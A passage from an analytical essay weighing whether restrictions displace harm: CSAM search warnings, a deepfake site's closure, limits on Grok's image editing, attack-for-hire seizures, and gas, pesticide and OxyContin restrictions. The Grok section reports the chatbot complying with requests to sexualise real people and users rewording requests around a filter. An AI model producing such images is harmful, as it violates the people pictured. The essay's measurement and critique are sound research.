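Lasting differences between countries cancel out in this calculation, as do changes that affect all of them equally. The method fails if something else changes in only one group. It therefore relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new message. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the groups had similar trends beforehand.

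Umbach and colleagues analysed 696,653 sessions from nine of the countries with the new message and 371,673 from Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google never showed such a notice. The new message reduced the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). In European countries alone, the fall was 5.6 points. A fall of 3.8 points means that the message stopped about one repeat searcher in 13 if half of all sessions would otherwise have included a repeat search, or about one in five if a fifth would have.

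The trends showed no sign of diverging before the launch, but the researchers had less than four weeks of earlier data to check. They also planned to compare speakers of different languages within the same country, such as English and Spanish speakers in the United States, but had to abandon this comparison because those trends had diverged before the launch. Losing it doesn't refute the main result, but it removes the check that would have best controlled for national news, which affects speakers of both languages.

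A news story distorted the comparison for two weeks. In March 2025, Danish police arrested a former politician over abuse material, and many Danes seem to have searched for the story. Google's software counted some of their queries as attempts to find abuse material. Because these people usually searched only once, the share of repeat searches in the comparison countries fell, which made the new message look less effective than it was.

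Selection bias could also hide part of the benefit. The sample includes only sessions with at least one search for abuse material. If the new message persuaded some of the less committed people never to search again, committed people would account for a larger share of the remaining sessions, and the rate of repeat searches could rise even though the message was working.

The 3.8-point difference is between the new message and the old one, so it doesn't measure the effect of having a warning at all. Only 0.73% of sessions, about 5,000 in the sample, included a click on a button for help. The main analysis left out the United Kingdom because the old notice there already had such a button. The share of sessions with a click there rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. Stop It Now's British website also gained about 33 visitors a day from the notice.

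### Searchers on the dark web

Ó Ciardha and colleagues tested warnings on people who had done more to hide. Ahmia, a search engine for Tor sites, blocks all sexual searches and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. For 70 days in late 2025, it rotated nine new messages, except on every tenth day, when it showed one at random for each search.

The share of warnings that led to a click for help rose from 8.73% to 15.67%. On the random days, a message about harm to children had the highest click rate, while a neutral description of the programme got 12.17%. Even the neutral message had a much higher rate than the old page, so Ahmia's simpler new layout probably explains part of the overall rise.

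The share of searches that triggered a warning did not detectably change. The best estimate was an 8% fall in the odds, with an interval from a 25% fall to a 13% rise, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Ahmia keeps no record of individual users, so the researchers could not tell whether someone who saw a particular message came back the next day.

Illegal searches on Ahmia had already fallen by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, while its total traffic doubled. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that this left less room for a further fall. However, *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (2024) found that 25 of Ahmia's 100 most popular queries in January 2023 were still for abuse material, although the search engine had been removing it from its results for years.

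### Do people look elsewhere?

Critics argued that the blocks would displace searching for abuse material as soon as Google and Microsoft announced them. The Conversation's *Blocks just move child porn under the counter* compared filtering to a newsagent moving pornography out of sight. On this view, a filter is a useful obstacle for people who might come across abuse material by accident or drift towards it, but determined people will still get it, mostly from places ordinary search engines don't reach.

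Determined people can search elsewhere when one service blocks them. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* found abuse material easy to reach through 21 of the 26 leading Tor search engines. Ofcom's *New research to support global efforts to tackle child sexual abuse* (2026) reports a survey of 20,592 people who had searched for such material on the dark web, in which 63% said they liked to use the dark web for this and 61% said they liked to use the open web. At least 24% must therefore use both, and could still use one if the other were blocked.

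Searches on Yandex did not rise in 2013, which suggests that not everyone who met a block went elsewhere. In Ofcom's survey, a third of respondents said that abuse material had become harder to get, compared with 23% who said it had become easier. On Pornhub, about 800,000 sessions began with a search that triggered a warning. These users did not typically leave the site straight away, and they watched about as many of its videos as other users who triggered a warning. Scanlan and colleagues take this to mean that they turned to legal pornography, a substitution that a child-protection charity would hope for, but they may have visited another site afterwards.

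The critics' concession about accidental exposure could be large. About a quarter of the people in Ofcom's survey said they first came across abuse material without looking for it, and Umbach and colleagues cite research in which most offenders said the same. Steel, however, found little evidence that people stumble on it while looking for legal material. Offenders have an obvious reason to call their first contact accidental, so the true share may be lower than they report.

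None of the studies followed individuals from one service to another:

| Study | Change in searches or attempts | What the researchers could see of users moving |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | Fell by 67% on Google | Only a rise on Yandex, which did not happen |
| Scanlan and colleagues | 82% of sessions had one warning, with no baseline | Only activity on Pornhub |
| Prichard and colleagues, three trials | 11 to 40 points fewer people tried to enter | Nothing after the click |
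| Umbach and colleagues | 3.8 points fewer repeat searches | Nothing outside Google |
| Ó Ciardha and colleagues | No detectable change on Ahmia | Nothing outside Ahmia |

Umbach and colleagues point out that someone who gives up after seeing Google's message looks the same in the logs as someone who switches to Tor. Of every 1,000 sessions, the new message prevents a repeat search in 38. If 20 of those people switched to Tor, the message would have stopped only 18 from looking. The logs can also understate the benefit, because someone who stops searching on Google may stop on every other service too, which Google would not see.

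Searches are also a poor measure of offences. Google and Ahmia try to remove abuse material from their results, so a user who ignores the warning and searches there again may find nothing. A block could prevent a lot of viewing without reducing searches. Searches could also fall sharply because people have learned to look elsewhere, in which case viewing might not fall.

### Who stops searching

Warnings seem to work better on curious or ambivalent people than on committed ones. In the decoy trials, they put off many visitors to a site offering legal pornography. They had a small effect on Google's users and no detectable effect on the number of searches on Ahmia, whose users are probably the most committed of the three groups. However, the decoy trials compared a warning with no warning, while Google and Ahmia compared new warnings with old ones. A new warning can add less if the old one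 was already deterring people, so the effects on Google and Ahmia could have been smaller even if all three groups were equally easy to deter.

Scanlan and colleagues identified a "persist" group of 5,637 Pornhub sessions, about a quarter of one percent of those with a warning, in which people kept searching no matter what they saw. The researchers put these users in the group for ignoring the warnings, so it is circular to conclude from their membership that they were the committed ones.

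False alarms also make warnings look more effective than they are. Someone who triggers a warning by mistake, such as a Dane reading about an arrest or a Pornhub user who typed an ambiguous term, will probably not search for abuse material afterwards, and will appear in the records as someone the warning deterred. A service with a less accurate filter could therefore seem to have a more effective warning.

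Surveys have the opposite bias. Only 34% of the people in Ofcom's survey remembered seeing a warning, and many said they ignored such messages. The survey reached people through their searches on the dark web, so it would have missed anyone a warning had stopped for good. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports on a smaller survey of more than 6,000 people who seek abuse material. Three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. That figure combines people who stopped with people who thought about it and carried on.

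Clicks for help don't fit the pattern as well, since they were far more common on Ahmia than on Google or Pornhub. Ahmia's users may be more troubled by what they do, or may trust Tor to keep them anonymous. A simpler explanation is that Ahmia shows a blocked user little else to click on, whereas Google puts its message above ordinary results. Users can also be committed without being skilled. *Measuring onion website discovery and Tor users' interests with honeypots* (2026), which used decoy sites on Tor, suggests that people who arrive through Ahmia may be less experienced than offenders who know where to go. Some may want the material badly but not yet know how to find it, and a block could matter more than a warning for them.

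A company could test this by grouping users by what they typed before their first warning, then randomly choosing which message each one sees. Everyone could still get a warning, and the company could compare how people with explicit or ambiguous queries respond to the same change. Umbach and colleagues recommend that companies introduce such messages through randomised trials. A chatbot company could use the same design for questions about violence, but it should not expect effects as large as those on the decoy sites, where people were only deciding whether to look at legal pornography.

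## Shutdowns and feature bans online

The studies of warnings mostly did not track people after they left the service that warned them. When a whole site closes or a popular tool becomes harder to reach, researchers can sometimes count what happens on its rivals. This is a *natural experiment*, a change outside the researchers' control that affects some people or places but not others. It comes closer to measuring substitution than one company's logs can. However, only one of the studies below tracks users from site to site, and it does so by internet address, which does not reliably identify a person.

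### The end of MrDeepFakes

Sexual deepfakes are fake sexual images or videos of real people, now mostly made with AI and without the person's consent. In February 2018, Reddit banned a deepfake forum with more than 90,000 subscribers. MrDeepFakes, one of the best-known sites for sharing sexual deepfakes, opened as a substitute within a week of the ban, and many of the forum's subscribers moved there, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026).

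MrDeepFakes closed on May 5, 2025, saying a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. One week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images when notified. President Trump had already indicated he would sign it, and it became law on May 19.

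Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened on three other sites. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board where people ask strangers to make sexual images. The other two were pornography sites, which the researchers call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. The data cover 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025.

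The researchers used *synthetic control*, a method that builds a stand-in for what would have happened without the event. The stand-in is a weighted mix of series that the event should not have affected, in this case other kinds of pornography on the same site. The researchers choose weights that make the mix follow the deepfake category as closely as possible before the event. They then keep the weights fixed and compare the two afterwards:

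Expected posts = w₁ × posts in category 1 + w₂ × posts in category 2 + …

Effect = actual posts − expected posts

The weights must add up to one, and none can be negative. Suppose that, before the event, two unaffected categories get 100 and 200 posts a week and the deepfake category gets 130. A mix of 70% of the first and 30% of the second also gives 130. If the two categories later grow to 110 and 220 posts, the same mix predicts 143 deepfake posts. If the actual number is 190, the estimated effect is 47 posts a week, whereas a before-and-after comparison would give 60.

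To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers treated each of the other categories in turn as if the event had affected it. If the deepfake category differs from its stand-in more than any of the 26 other categories differ from theirs, the p-value is 1 in 27, or 0.037. On 4chan there were only ten boards to compare, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.10, however large the effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count the 4chan result as significant because its p-value is the lowest possible, but it is weaker evidence than the other results.

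| Site and category | Change in posts per week | Change in newly active contributors per week | p-value for posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | +11 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | No reliable estimate | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | No reliable estimate | 0.167 |

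A newly active contributor is someone who had not posted in the previous two months. The increases were large on two of the sites. Website A's deepfake category averaged about 1,500 posts a week over the study, so the increase of 737 was roughly half its average. The increase was about a third of the average on the 4chan board and about a ninth on Website B.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call deepfake activity resilient because none of the three sites showed a lasting, statistically reliable fall, and each had at least one category that grew faster than expected. They also found no evidence that the sites were taking images down. Their study therefore measures how people reacted to the prospect of enforcement and provides little evidence about the effects of enforcement itself.

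The posts are also a close measure of harm, because publishing a sexual deepfake harms the person in it. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan and classified 86% as requests for sexual deepfakes. Most seemed to concern private individuals, often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

### Too much growth to be substitution

MrDeepFakes was too small for contributors moving to the other sites to account for most of the growth there. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes over the site's seven years, or about 130 a week. The three significant increases add up to more than 4,100 a week. If all of that were substitution, s in the formula for harm prevented would be about 30, meaning that every post lost on MrDeepFakes led to about 30 elsewhere.

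The comparison is rough because posts on 4chan include replies without images, and MrDeepFakes may have been much busier in its last year than in its first. Still, Website A alone gained more than five times MrDeepFakes' average. Some of the new posts may have come from people who used to watch on MrDeepFakes without posting, or from people who first heard of such sites in the news.

Part of the increase might also have come from improvements in AI image tools, and so might have happened without either event. Synthetic control removes growth that deepfakes share with other kinds of pornography, but better face-swapping software would increase the number of deepfakes and have little effect on the other kinds.

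Users on Website B choose their own tags, so some may also have changed their tags instead of their behaviour. The "celebrities" tag could have started to look risky. If everyone who stopped using it switched to "AI-generated", that would account for 65 of the 103 extra posts.

The study can't show how many of MrDeepFakes' users found a replacement, because that would require recognising the same people on both sites. None of this suggests that the shutdown reduced the number of deepfakes.

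### Two events in one week

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the vote and the shutdown as one compound event because their data can't separate the two. Their counts are weekly, so only about one observation falls between the vote and the shutdown, and every site they studied was exposed to both. The law may also have led the service provider to withdraw, causing the shutdown, though nobody has confirmed this.

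The two events could have had opposite effects. The prospect of prosecution might have stopped 300 posts a week on Website A while the shutdown added 1,037, for the same net increase of 737. The law would then have reduced posting despite the net increase. The paper says in places that the act's passage caused the increases, but its design can't show that. Knowing where the contributors lived would help separate the two effects, since people outside the United States also lost MrDeepFakes but had less reason to fear American prosecution.

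Other events fell in the same weeks. On Website A, posting seems to have started rising in mid-March, more than a month before the vote. March 16 was the deadline for sites to assess their risks under Britain's Online Safety Act. When the researchers moved the start of the event back to that date, the estimated increase barely changed, at 763 posts a week. Users may have been anticipating the American law, reacting to the British one, or neither. An incident had taken all of 4chan offline from April 14 to 25, so the vote came three days into its recovery.

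The largest proportional increase was on Website A, the site hardest for any law to reach. It seems to use infrastructure in Belize and offers no formal way to request removal, while Website B publishes a contact for complaints and keeps a list of over 700 parties whose material it will not host. Website A's larger increase would make sense if people prefer sites that ignore the law, but three sites are too few to establish a pattern.

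### Grok's paywall and editing limits

On the social network X, users can prompt the chatbot Grok in a public thread, where everyone can see its reply. In December 2025, Grok gained the ability to edit images, and people began using it to undress women in photos that others had posted. Before that, someone who wanted such a picture had to find a suitable tool, upload a photo, generate the image in private and post it, but with Grok they could do all of this with a single public request.

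*Grok'd*, a report by the Centre for Information Resilience, records more than 1,600 requests for abusive images in one hour on January 7, 2026. Of these, 72% concerned women, and nearly all of the requests about women were sexualised.

In response, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers on January 9. On January 14, it announced technical restrictions to stop people from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing. Despite the paywall, CIR found that Grok's own website still produced such images for anyone, without a login, a bank card or an identity check. Users who met the paywall on X therefore had a very close substitute, since they could open the same tool in another browser tab.

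The best later evidence comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They repeatedly sampled Grok's public replies between February 19 and March 27, 2026, and analysed 50,041 conversations in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of them, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 (3.05% of all the conversations analysed) a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 cases the users presented themselves as the person pictured, so some of those images may have been consensual.

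These figures show that the January limits did not stop the abuse, but not whether they reduced it, because the whole sample comes from afterwards. The roughly 41 confirmed cases a day in this sample can't be compared with the 1,600 requests in an hour that CIR found to measure any decline. CIR searched for abusive requests by keyword, whether or not Grok complied, while Fontana and colleagues sampled an unknown fraction of all conversations and counted only the requests that succeeded.

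Even if the share of abusive images was also 3% before the limits, the limits could still have reduced their number. Suppose people requested 100,000 images a day before the paywall and 20,000 after it, with 3% of them abusive in both periods. The number of abusive images would have fallen from 3,000 a day to 600. If the paywall put off ordinary users more than abusive ones, the share could have doubled to 6% while the number fell to 1,200.

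The kinds of requests that succeeded suggest that the editing limits had gaps. More than half of the confirmed cases involved changing someone's clothes for a sexualised outfit, but only 5.2% involved swimwear. A filter may have caught the word "bikini" and led users to ask for other costumes instead, but without earlier data this is a guess.

### Did easy access create abusers?

If most people who used Grok to make such images had already been making them elsewhere, many of them could return to dedicated "nudifier" apps when X restricted it. Ding and colleagues note that one early app, DeepNude, already had more than 95,000 active users in the 2010s. But if Grok drew in people who would never have looked for such an app, a restriction could stop many of them permanently.

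CIR examined the 20 most prolific accounts in its data, partly to test its theory that people were opening new accounts to avoid being held responsible. Only six had joined X in 2025, so the theory could apply to at most those six. But the age of an account doesn't show when its owner began abusing people. The owner of a ten-year-old account could have made their first fake nude in January, and a new account could belong to an experienced abuser.

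Fontana and colleagues found that the 1,526 cases came from 839 people, or 4.2% of those who requested any image. Most of these 839 people (669) had only one confirmed case. The other 170 accounted for 56% of all cases, and the nine most active people accounted for a fifth.

Sampling exaggerates the number of people with only one case, so that number is weaker evidence of casual abuse than it seems. If the sample included a tenth of all conversations, someone who made ten abusive images would appear in it once on average. The paywall may also have removed casual users who wouldn't pay, even before the study began.

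Because cases were concentrated among repeat users, X could have prevented up to 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%) by banning each person after their first confirmed case. This figure assumes that nobody would have returned under a new account or switched to another tool. CIR points out that a paywall makes returning harder because subscribers usually have to provide billing details, although X also accepts cryptocurrency.

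No published data track the same users before and after the January limits. X could check its own records to see whether the people who made such images in early January subscribed, stopped or moved to Grok's website. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues applied for official access to X's data to study Grok's risks, and X refused.

### Seizing attack-for-hire sites

The evidence is much better for "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a computer or website with traffic until it drops offline. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need no technical skill. Most customers seem to be young people who want to knock opponents out of online games.

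On December 14, 2022, police from several countries seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) combined records of web visits with millions of records of attacks. Twenty-five of the 48 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned, typically within two days.

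The seizures had an effect even though the reopened sites returned quickly. Visits to those sites were 80–90% lower than before the seizures. That drop overstates the effect on attacks, which fell by only 20–40% worldwide and recovered in about six weeks. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post by the same researchers, reports that the recovery came from many smaller services, while two major booters survived both rounds of seizures.

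These figures allow a rough estimate of substitution:

Fall in attacks = share of attacks from seized booters × fall in their activity × (1 − s)

Suppose the seized booters had carried out 70% of all attacks and their activity fell by 85%, in line with visits to their sites. Without substitution, attacks would have fallen by about 60%. They actually fell by around 30%, which would mean customers replaced about half of the lost attacks elsewhere, so s would be about 0.5. It would be about 0.3 if the seized booters' share was 50%, and about 0.6 if it was 90%.

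This estimate relies on website visits, which may not reflect attacks. Some customers connect their own software directly to a booter and never open its website. One of them kept sending requests to a seized booter for months, apparently without noticing the seizure. If the heaviest users stayed while casual visitors left, activity fell by less than 85% and the true s is lower.

The researchers could also see some people looking for a replacement, because police redirected visitors from the seized sites to a page the researchers hosted. About a quarter of the 653,107 IP addresses that reached this page had tried more than one seized site. Several people can share an IP address, and one person can use many. The page also could not record anyone who went straight to a booter that was still running.

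After six weeks, the total number of attacks doesn't reveal s for the original customers. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) found in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* that booters depend on a stream of users who buy a few attacks and then stop. Many of December's customers may have given up for good while newcomers took their place. The number of attacks would recover whether the original customers returned or newcomers replaced them, but a policy aimed at newcomers would make sense only in the second case.

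A 30% fall that lasted six weeks would have prevented about as many attacks as normally occur in 13 days. If the fall had faded steadily over that time, it would have prevented half as many. Police often time these operations for Christmas, when attacks usually rise, so even a short fall can be useful.

The May seizures had almost no measurable effect on attacks. This may be because most of the seized sites had already lost most of their visitors in December, leaving little to disrupt. Operators also seem to have been better prepared, since the typical time from registering a new address to being back online fell from eight hours to two.

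Earlier operations show that the target matters. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, estimated the effects of several:

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Police close one large booter, Webstresser (April 2018) | −21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators (December 2018) | −32% | 10 weeks |

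Closing the forum section had the longest effect, perhaps because that was where customers went to find substitutes. After the Webstresser operation, attacks fell in most countries, but those on the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led it.

In all of these studies, the researchers measured attacks with decoy servers that mimic the machines booters exploit. Attack counts are a better measure of harm than website visits, but the decoys detect only certain kinds of attack. If customers switched to another kind, the decoys would record fewer attacks even if the total had not fallen. Vu and colleagues partly guarded against this by also using a security company's data, which included other kinds of attack, and the totals that booters publish about themselves.

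### Police adverts

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency tried to reach customers before they found a booter. It bought Google adverts that told young people in the UK who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. During 2017, attacks had been growing in both the UK and the United States. Collier and colleagues scaled both countries' figures to the same starting level and compared the slopes of the trends:

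| Country | Slope in 2017 | Slope during the adverts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| United States | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |

The two changes differ by 4.8, more than enough to account for all of the UK's earlier growth. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Attacks did not fall. This fits the theory that the adverts discouraged newcomers, since existing customers had no need to search for a booter. A newcomer who loses interest also doesn't need a substitute. After the campaign ended, the UK figures stayed flat until August and then began to grow again.

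The comparison rests on one treated country, where other things happened at the same time. On December 19, 2017, just before the adverts began, a British court sentenced a teenager for his part in a large booter. The researchers' model links that case to a fall of about 20% in UK attacks, though only for three weeks. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) adds that police were also visiting potential offenders at home, which may have had more effect than an advert. People clicked on the adverts only 517 times in January 2018, so if the adverts were the main cause of the difference, they worked mainly by being seen.

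Moneva and Leukfeldt tested seven later campaigns in six European countries by comparing attacks in each country with attacks in similar countries that had no adverts. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal and rose by 30% during one of the Dutch campaigns. The other five campaigns showed no statistically significant change. If adverts could produce an effect as large as the one seen in the UK, it should have appeared more consistently, so these results give good reason to doubt that adverts alone stopped the growth there.

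These results don't rule out a smaller benefit, because the estimates were so imprecise that a 15% fall would probably have gone undetected in most of the countries. The data also showed where the victims were, but not where the attackers were. In one booter's leaked records, 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that is typical, adverts that cut attacks by Dutch customers by a fifth would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by only about a tenth.

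### Why the results differed

The cases differ in how easily people could find a replacement, how much they wanted one, and what the researchers were able to count.

| Case | Nearest substitute | Users | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrDeepFakes | Large free sites with the same material | People who post or request images | Posts on other sites |
| Grok's limits | A subscription, or Grok's own website | Many occasional users, and a few who made most of the images | Abusive images on X, only after the limits |
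| Booter seizures | Other booters at similar prices | Mostly young and inexperienced | Attacks, and visits to the closed sites |
| Police adverts | None needed by those who lose interest | Newcomers | Attacks on targets in each country |

Booters were nearly interchangeable, so a lack of close substitutes can't explain why attacks fell for weeks while deepfake posts did not. The effort of switching may better explain the difference. A booter's customer lost an account and any money in it, then had to find another seller and decide whether to trust it. That was harder than usual after December 2022, because a major directory of booters had closed and police were running fake booters. Someone who used MrDeepFakes only had to visit another free site.

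Small obstacles, such as having to pay in Bitcoin, can stop many people. When PayPal cut off booters, only 11% of one booter's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues describe. Some of the rest may have gone to a competitor. A chatbot's refusal is a much smaller obstacle, because the user can paste the same request into another free chatbot within seconds.

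How much harm a delay prevents also depends on what people want. A teenager who wants to knock an opponent out of tonight's game has no use for an attack next week, so even a day without a booter can prevent the attack. A fake nude of a classmate does much the same harm whenever it is posted, and the person who wants one can keep looking. People who plan a shooting over several months are more like the person seeking the fake nude, although some may change their minds in that time.

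## Restrictions on gas, pesticides and drugs

Unlike researchers who study a website, public health researchers can count the harm itself, because countries register almost every death. Their counts cover the years before and after a restriction and include people who found a substitute. If a ban cuts deaths from one product by 100 a year and total deaths also fall by 100, there was probably little substitution. If total deaths stay the same, people probably found something just as deadly, unless an unrelated change raised other deaths.

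### Household gas in Britain

In 1963, household gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales, because it contained carbon monoxide. Over the next dozen years, suppliers switched to gas that contained almost none. They weren't trying to prevent suicide, so the timing of the switch didn't depend on how many people were suicidal.

Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that annual suicides fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. By 1975, suicide by household gas had almost disappeared.

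These figures allow a rough estimate of substitution. About 2,290 of the 1963 suicides involved gas, but the total fell by 2,021, so suicides by other methods rose by about 265. Even if all 265 people would otherwise have used gas, other methods replaced only about 12% of the gas suicides, so s would be about 0.12 in the formula for harm prevented.

In *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides fell among men and women of every age, along with the carbon monoxide content of the gas. Suicides by other methods generally rose. Kreitman concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced this pattern. This conclusion is reasonable, since anything that made fewer people suicidal should have reduced suicides by every method.

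Scotland made the same change to its gas but seemed to benefit much less. The systematic review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* reports that gas suicides there fell by 95% between 1962 and 1975, but total suicides fell by only 10%. Increases in other methods offset about three-quarters of the fall in gas suicides. The review also cites an analysis in which the rate of suicide by other methods rose by 28% in England and Wales. If that increase is applied to the 1963 figures, suicides by other methods would have replaced about 40% of the gas suicides instead of 12%, so the estimate depends heavily on which data the analyst uses.

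Researchers disagree about what these increases mean. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew argue that other suicides rose in Scotland and the Netherlands at the same time as the gas changed, but not because of it. Kreitman and Platt suggest unemployment as a possible cause in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*. It correlated at 0.88 with suicides by methods other than gas between 1955 and 1980. If unemployment caused the increase, few people switched to other methods, and the new gas prevented more deaths than the change in total suicides suggests. But two figures that both rise for years will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

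Suicides by other methods rose in eight of the 13 countries that *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* covers, fell in two and did not change in three. Coincidence is a less convincing explanation for rises in eight countries than in two, unless the same economic trends affected all of them. Some people probably did switch to another method. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* is therefore misleading when it says that the British decline came without a compensatory increase in other methods.

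*Suicide epidemics* covers 1919 to 1935, when gas suicides first became common in England and Wales, so it provides a check on the effects of removing gas. Among men, gas suicides rose by 7.4 per 100,000 and suicides by other methods fell by 0.9, so most of the gas suicides seem to have been additional deaths. The Great Depression may have contributed, but it would be odd for a depression to increase suicides by only one method.

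### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka's suicide rate climbed from 17 per 100,000 people in 1977 to 47 in 1995, then fell to 24 by 2005, according to *Policymaking ‘under the radar’*. Most of these suicides involved pesticides, which many farming families keep at home. Between 1984 and 1997, the government banned the most toxic ones.

The bans probably don't explain the whole decline. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975-2012* reports that rates among people aged 17 to 25 began to fall in the early 1980s, before most of these bans, although rates fell in every age group only after the most toxic class of pesticides was gone. Better transport and medical care may also have saved people who would have died in earlier years.

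*Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang et al., 2017) studied a later round of bans, in which Sri Lanka phased out three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011. It projected the trend from 2001 to 2010 forward and compared it with the actual number of suicides. In 2015, there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected (95% confidence interval 574 to 1,389), 394 more suicides by other methods, and 495 fewer suicides in total (191 to 828). The numbers don't add up exactly because each comes from a separate statistical model.

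The estimate of 394 extra deaths from substitution assumes that, without the bans, the rate of suicide by other methods would have kept falling as it had before. Between 2011 and 2015, that rate hardly changed, rising from 9.9 to 10.1 per 100,000, so a simple before-and-after comparison would find almost no substitution. If the decline was about to end even without the bans, the 394 extra deaths were not due to substitution. Knipe and colleagues had no comparison country with which to test the assumption.

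The table gives the change in each case. The last column shows how much of the change in the restricted method was offset by an opposite change in other methods.

| Case | Gas or pesticide suicides | Other methods | All suicides | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas removed, England and Wales, 1963–1975 (deaths a year) | About −2,290 | About +265 | −2,021 | 12% |
| Gas removed, Scotland, 1962–1975 (per 100,000) | −4.0 | +3.1 | −0.9 | 77% |
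| Gas introduced, men in England and Wales, 1919–1935 (per 100,000) | +7.4 | −0.9 | +6.5 | 12% |
| Pesticides banned, Sri Lanka, 2015 (deaths compared with trend) | −937 | +394 | −495 | 42–47% |

Total suicides fell in all three cases of removal, even where the offset was large.

A ban can also save lives when almost everyone substitutes, provided the substitute is less deadly. For a given group of people:

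s = share who switch × (risk of death with the substitute / risk of death with the original)

Suppose 90% of the people who would have taken a banned pesticide take another that is a fifth as deadly. Then s is 0.18, and the ban prevents 82% of the deaths. Something similar seems to have happened in Western Samoa. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* reports that suicides there rose after a highly toxic pesticide arrived and fell after a ban, while suicide attempts did not follow the same pattern. This suggests that people's intent changed much less than their chance of surviving.

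### OxyContin and heroin

In August 2010, Purdue Pharma replaced its opioid painkiller OxyContin with a version that was harder to misuse. Patients who took the pills as prescribed got the same pain relief as before. Over the next four years, the share of Americans who said they misused OxyContin fell by about 40%.

The change reached every US state at once, so *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compares states where many people had misused OxyContin with states where few had. Before 2010, heroin death rates were nearly the same in both groups. Afterwards, they rose much faster in the states with more misuse. Each additional percentage point in a state's pre-2010 misuse rate was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013.

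The national heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by only 21% without the new pill, which would attribute up to 80% of the increase to the pill. The estimate depends on what would have happened in a state where nobody had misused OxyContin, and no such state existed.

Total overdose deaths did not measurably fall. Heroin deaths rose most in the places where the most people had lost a drug they were using, which suggests substitution. Without that pattern, the result for total deaths could also mean that OxyContin had never mattered and that the same people would have died of something else. Alpert and colleagues conclude that substitution completely undid the benefits, but their estimates for total deaths are too imprecise to establish that. The estimates are also compatible with a modest benefit or a net increase in deaths.

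In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) found in monthly data that heroin deaths began to rise sharply in September 2010, one month after the change. They also divided the states into four groups by whether heroin and oxycodone, OxyContin's active ingredient, had been common there. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the change in every group except the one where both drugs had been common. In states with a lot of oxycodone but little heroin, the new pill may have saved lives.

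Other researchers have objected that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths had been rising slowly since 2007, but reply that this doesn't explain why they suddenly rose so much faster in 2010. A more serious rival explanation is Florida's crackdown on clinics that sold opioids to customers from across the eastern United States. Most of it took effect in the second half of 2011, too late to have started the rise. Between August 2010 and the end of 2014, heroin deaths multiplied by 4.5 in the states that had relied on these clinics, but also by 3.5 elsewhere. Evans and colleagues conclude that the crackdown can explain at most a quarter of the increase in the states that had relied on the clinics.

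Heroin's danger helps explain how total deaths could stay level when many people stopped misusing pills. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who misuse pain medicines die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. By these estimates, heroin is about 3.3 times as deadly, so s would reach 1 if 30% of the people who gave up pills moved to heroin. OxyContin was probably more dangerous than the average pain medicine, so the real threshold may be higher than 30%.

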